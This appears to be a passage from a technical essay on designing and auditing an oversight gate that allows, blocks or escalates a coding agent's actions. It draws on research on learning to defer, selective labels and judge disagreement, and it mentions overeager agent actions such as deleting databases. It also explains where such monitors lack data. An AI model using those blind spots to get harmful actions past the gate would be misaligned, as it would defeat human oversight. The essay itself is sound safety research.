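Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, did something similar with reinforcement learning. Their model receives each image and the number of images it has already sent to a person, and it must keep the share it sends within set limits. The simulated reviewers improve as they warm up, then get worse as they tire. On four image data sets, the system was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of human involvement, and it worked with patterns of fatigue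 it hadn't been trained on. Its reward counted all errors as equally bad, though, so a gate would need a different one.

Mou and colleagues instead gave their model the reviewer's recent record. They tested it on image labelling, using simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed over time as it had for three real annotators. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, but the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changes during a session, since withholding the reviewer's record reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A simple count of recent prompts might therefore give a gate much of the same benefit.

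These results show that accounting for changes in the reviewer helps, but not that joint training is the best way to do it. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mou and colleagues compared their systems with separate, calibrated models of the case and the reviewer's fatigue.

Both approaches also need up-to-date information about the reviewer. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely asks a person can't detect when that person has recovered, so they suggest asking occasionally to check. Operators of a gate could do this with harmless test prompts that look dangerous, much as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment. But each test would use some of the reviewer's attention.

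## Learning when harm is rare and blocked actions leave no outcome

Both kinds of training need actions with known outcomes, and a gate makes these hard to collect. Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have done harm, and often nobody checks whether an allowed one did. Harmful examples are especially scarce. Auto mode's published miss rate for overeager actions is based on 52 real cases.

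*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. Selective labels are outcomes that people can observe only because of an earlier decision. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a court date only if the judge grants bail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes an older version in medicine, called verification bias. If doctors choose which patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates of how well a cheaper test works can be wrong.

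### How the next overseer goes wrong

Suppose the gate sends the 3% group in the running example to a reviewer, who rejects six of the nine harmful actions and none of the harmless ones. The other 294 actions run, and three of them do harm. An overseer trained only on actions that ran would learn that about 1% of such actions are harmful (3/294). The gate would then allow all 300 without review, resulting in nine misses instead of three.

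Developers could correct this if they had recorded everything the reviewer knew, but the reviewer may have remembered a conversation with the user that the overseer never saw. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that standard corrections fail when past decisions depended on unrecorded information that also predicts the outcome.

This mistake produces misses that someone may notice, but the opposite mistake can last indefinitely. If an overseer wrongly scores the 1% group at 2.5%, the gate blocks that group's actions, which adds a loss of 300, and the blocked actions produce no outcomes that could show the score is wrong.

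*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example, which we can picture as a bank where every applicant would repay. The bank lends to one of two types of applicant, 10% of the total, and refuses the other. Its model is so simple that raising the predicted chance of repayment for one type lowers it for the other. Each time the bank retrains the model on its borrowers, who all repaid, the model gives the refused 90% the lowest chance of repayment it can.

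Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, found a similar problem using real credit score data. They simulated a bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank first lent only to people above a cutoff credit score, then used the results to train a model to make later lending decisions. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the new policy was essentially useless, however much data the bank had. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a series of hard cutoffs can fail to reach the best policy, and that giving every applicant some chance of a loan solves the problem.

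The improvement comes from collecting outcomes for every kind of applicant, which would help a calibrated model too. The paper presents it as a case for "learning to decide" instead of "learning to predict", but acknowledges that predictions that account for the missing data may avoid the problem.

### Testing a new cutoff on old data

Selective labels also make it easier to test a stricter gate than a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this from his own work on small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a model would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no record when the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

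Suppose a company wants to raise its cutoff from 2% to 10%, which would allow the 300 actions in the 3% group that the gate has always blocked. If all 300 are harmless, the change reduces total loss by 300. If all are harmful, it increases total loss by 14,700. The true figure is an increase of 150, but the company's records are consistent with anything in this range. Calibrated scores would narrow this range, but the company can't check whether scores above the old cutoff are still calibrated.

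### What each kind of training is missing

Calibration requires data on how often actions at each score cause harm, but a gate that blocks every action scored above 2% produces no outcomes for those actions. Decision-focused learning requires the loss from the response that the gate didn't choose. If the gate can only allow or block, both methods are missing the same information, because whether an action is harmful determines the loss from either response.

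Decision-focused learning needs fewer labels for actions far from the cutoff, because the gate should block the 60% group whether its true harm rate is 60% or 30%. But if the gate can also send actions to a reviewer, learning when to do so requires information about how the reviewer would have judged the actions it never sent.

Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, adapted decision-focused learning to missing outcomes. They again used the problem of crossing a 5 × 5 grid, but the data now contained only the total cost of the route someone had taken, not the cost of each road. They compared three ways to make up for the missing costs:

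- The direct method fits a model to the observed costs and uses its predictions in place of the missing ones.
- Inverse weighting uses only the observed costs, and counts each one more heavily the less likely the past decision was.
- The doubly robust method starts with the direct method's predictions and uses the weighted observations to correct their errors.

All three assume that past decisions didn't depend on unrecorded information about the costs, and that they varied enough to reveal the cost of every alternative. A reviewer can violate the first assumption by acting on something that wasn't recorded. A gate with a fixed cutoff violates the second because it always makes the same decision at a given score.

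The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, with 1,600 past trips on randomly chosen routes. "Wrong" means the model lacks two of the terms it needs. The two-stage method doesn't use a separate model to fill in costs.

| Model that chooses routes | Model that fills in costs | Two-stage | SPO+, direct | SPO+, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
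| Wrong | Correct | 8.34 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.35 | 7.47 | 6.36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8.34 | 7.41 | 6.46 |

(The doubly robust figures are for a version that limits extreme weights. Inverse weighting alone did much worse because its estimates varied so much.)

Decision-focused learning greatly reduced the regret of a misspecified model when another model predicted the missing costs accurately, but most of that advantage disappeared when the cost model was poor. Developers who train on decisions therefore still need accurate predictions when outcomes are missing. Hu and colleagues recommend a flexible model for filling in the costs and a simpler one for making the decisions.

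The first row supports decision-focused learning, because SPO+ did slightly better even with correct models. Earlier experiments with complete data found the opposite.

*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose decisions determine what data it gets next. The learner adds random variation to its predictions so that it tries different decisions. Each update combines the observed cost with estimates of the unobserved ones. On four problems, the learner had lower average regret than three methods that learn only to predict costs from the same partial feedback. On one of these, the route problem, though, two standard algorithms for linear costs did slightly better than the learner.

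When the learner received the cost of each part of its decision instead of only the total, its regret fell by 26% to 58% on the three synthetic problems and by about 39% on a scheduling problem with real electricity prices. For a coding agent, this suggests recording which command caused the damage, not just that a task went wrong. But trying a dangerous command could destroy a database, which is far worse than the few minutes lost by trying a slow route.

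### Auditing the allowed actions

Developers can estimate how many harmful actions a gate allowed by checking a random sample of the actions that ran. For example, if the gate allowed 10,000 actions and people find one harmful action in a random sample of 200, the estimated number of misses is 1/200 × 10,000 = 50.

The exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.013% to 2.75%, so there could be between 1 and about 275 misses. At 49 per miss, the loss is between 49 and about 13,500. The audit can't show that the allowed actions are, on average, below the gate's 2% cutoff. Even if it had found no harmful actions, there could still be up to about 150 misses.

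The estimate's precision depends mostly on the number of harmful actions in the sample. To reduce the standard error to a fifth of the estimate, auditors need about 25 harmful actions. If 0.5% of allowed actions are harmful, they would need to label about 5,000, half of all those the gate allowed.

Auditors can do somewhat better by checking more of the actions with higher scores. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring allowed actions include 38 harmful ones and the other 8,000 include 12. Auditors label 100 from each group, which is 5% of the first and 1.25% of the second, and on average find about two harmful actions in the 200. If they ignored how they chose the sample, they would estimate about 100 misses when there are 50.

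Weighting each labelled action by the inverse of its sampling rate corrects the estimate. An action with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 actions when it is selected, and one with a 1.25% chance counts as 80. The average estimate is then 1.9 × 20 + 0.15 × 80 = 50, which is correct. But the standard error falls only from 50 to about 41, partly because a single harmful action from the larger group adds 80 to the estimate. The same weights work in training with either log loss or hinge loss.

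### Finding out about blocked actions

Weighting can't recover the outcomes of actions that never run, because their sampling rate is zero and the weight would be 1/0. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such gaps are common, since people decide some kinds of case the same way every time. For the missing outcomes, a model can only extrapolate from other cases. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulation, a doubly robust method diverged under a hard cutoff.

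Valdrighi and colleagues instead trained their model against the worst case within a plausible range for each refused applicant. It performed nearly the same as a model trained on every outcome. However, the range depends on how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants, which a bank can't learn from accepted applicants alone. The researchers suggest estimating this difference by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

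A gate could let through a small random sample of the actions it would otherwise block, to learn their outcomes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) shows that, when later rewards count for less, the best policy accepts more cases at first and becomes stricter as it observes more outcomes. The early outcomes are worth some losses because they improve later decisions.

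In the running example, letting a random 2% of the blocked actions run would allow six from the 3% group and two from the 60% group. Each action from the 3% group adds 0.5 to the expected loss (0.03 × 49 − 0.97), and each from the 60% group adds 29. The eight trials yield eight labels and add 61 in total, about a tenth of the gate's usual loss. Almost all of this added loss comes from the 60% group, where the labels wouldn't change any decision. Random trials just above the cutoff add much less expected loss, but one of them might still delete a production database.

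Having people label a random sample of the blocked actions is safer. At 0.4 per review, eight labels cost 3.2. Reviewers can read each command alongside the user's request, or run it on a disposable copy of the system, without risking anything real.

The drawback is that a reviewer's label is often a judgment about what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It evaluates two groups of cases separately, using ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses where it isn't. Developers of a gate could do the same, so that a reviewer's wrong guesses aren't counted as evidence of real harm.

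### Asking for help at random

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) built random checks into the gate that decides when an agent should seek help from a person or a tool. The gate is designed to request help as rarely as possible while limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have improved the result. If the help is a reviewer who catches all harm, that limit applies to the share of harmful actions that get through.

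The system can measure whether help was useful only when the agent asks for it. The agent therefore always asks when a score is at or above the cutoff, and asks with a small fixed probability when the score is below. If one of these random requests is useful, the cutoff falls, so the agent asks more often. If help is useful above the cutoff, the cutoff rises slightly. If the agent asks 5% of the time below the cutoff, each useful request there counts as 20, again by inverse weighting.

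This kind of exploration is much safer than letting blocked actions run, because the random choice always adds a check. It can find misses among actions the gate would otherwise allow, but it can't show what an automatically blocked action would have done.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the system on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three older language models. They set the limit to match how often each model failed to ask for useful help when it decided for itself. One type of learned score led to fewer requests than the model's own choices in all 12 combinations of task and model, and another did so in 11. The model's stated confidence was an unreliable score and sometimes led to more requests.

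The system learns its scores by training on the Brier score, with inverse weights for the missing outcomes, then adjusts the cutoff separately to meet the limit. The results support combining probability estimates with a limit on errors, but Kiyani and colleagues didn't compare this approach with training the score on decision loss.

They also prove a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the data arise, but it is weak when harm is rare. With random requests 5% of the time, the guarantee comes within five percentage points of the limit, at 95% confidence, only after about 280,000 cases where help would have been useful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, that takes about 280 million actions. The system may do much better in practice than the guarantee can establish.

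### When judges disagree about harm

Audits and reviews also depend on people agreeing about which actions are harmful. Turan tested this by having a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each labelled the 125 mostly difficult actions from the fatigue simulation as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The majority label matched Turan's label 74% of the time.

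The pragmatic simulated reviewer considered 30% of the actions unsafe and the cautious one 64%, so an overseer calibrated to one would have a calibration error of at least 34 percentage points by the other's labels. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

A score of 30% may mean that three in ten such actions do damage, or that three in ten judges would object to each of them. If the score measures objections, a gate with a 2% cutoff blocks any action that more than one judge in 50 considers harmful, which few operators would have intended if they chose 2% as a tolerable chance of damage.

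Decision loss has the same problem. Suppose one of three judges calls an action harmful. If developers train on the majority label, allowing the action has no loss. If they average the loss over the judges, allowing it has a loss of 49/3, or about 16, and blocking it 0.67. The two methods lead to opposite decisions, so developers choose a policy before training starts when they choose how to combine the labels.

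Some of the disagreement between judges may be about how bad a mistake would be, rather than about facts. Turan found that it was mostly about how much risk to tolerate. Two judges may agree that a command has a 3% chance of deleting something important but disagree about whether it should run. If developers train an overseer on the judges' decisions about what should run, its scores already reflect how bad the judges think a miss is, and a 2% cutoff counts that a second time. Developers can reduce this problem by asking judges only what the action would do and whether the user authorized it, then using the cutoff to account for how bad a miss would be. Judges may still disagree about authorization when the user's request was vague.

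Small labelling errors also matter more when harm is rare. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless actions harmful, an audit of 200 harmless actions will count two as harmful on average. Scaled up to 10,000 allowed actions, that gives an estimate of 100 misses when there were none. Having a second person check every action labelled harmful would catch many of these errors with little extra work, but it wouldn't find the harmful actions that the first judge called safe.
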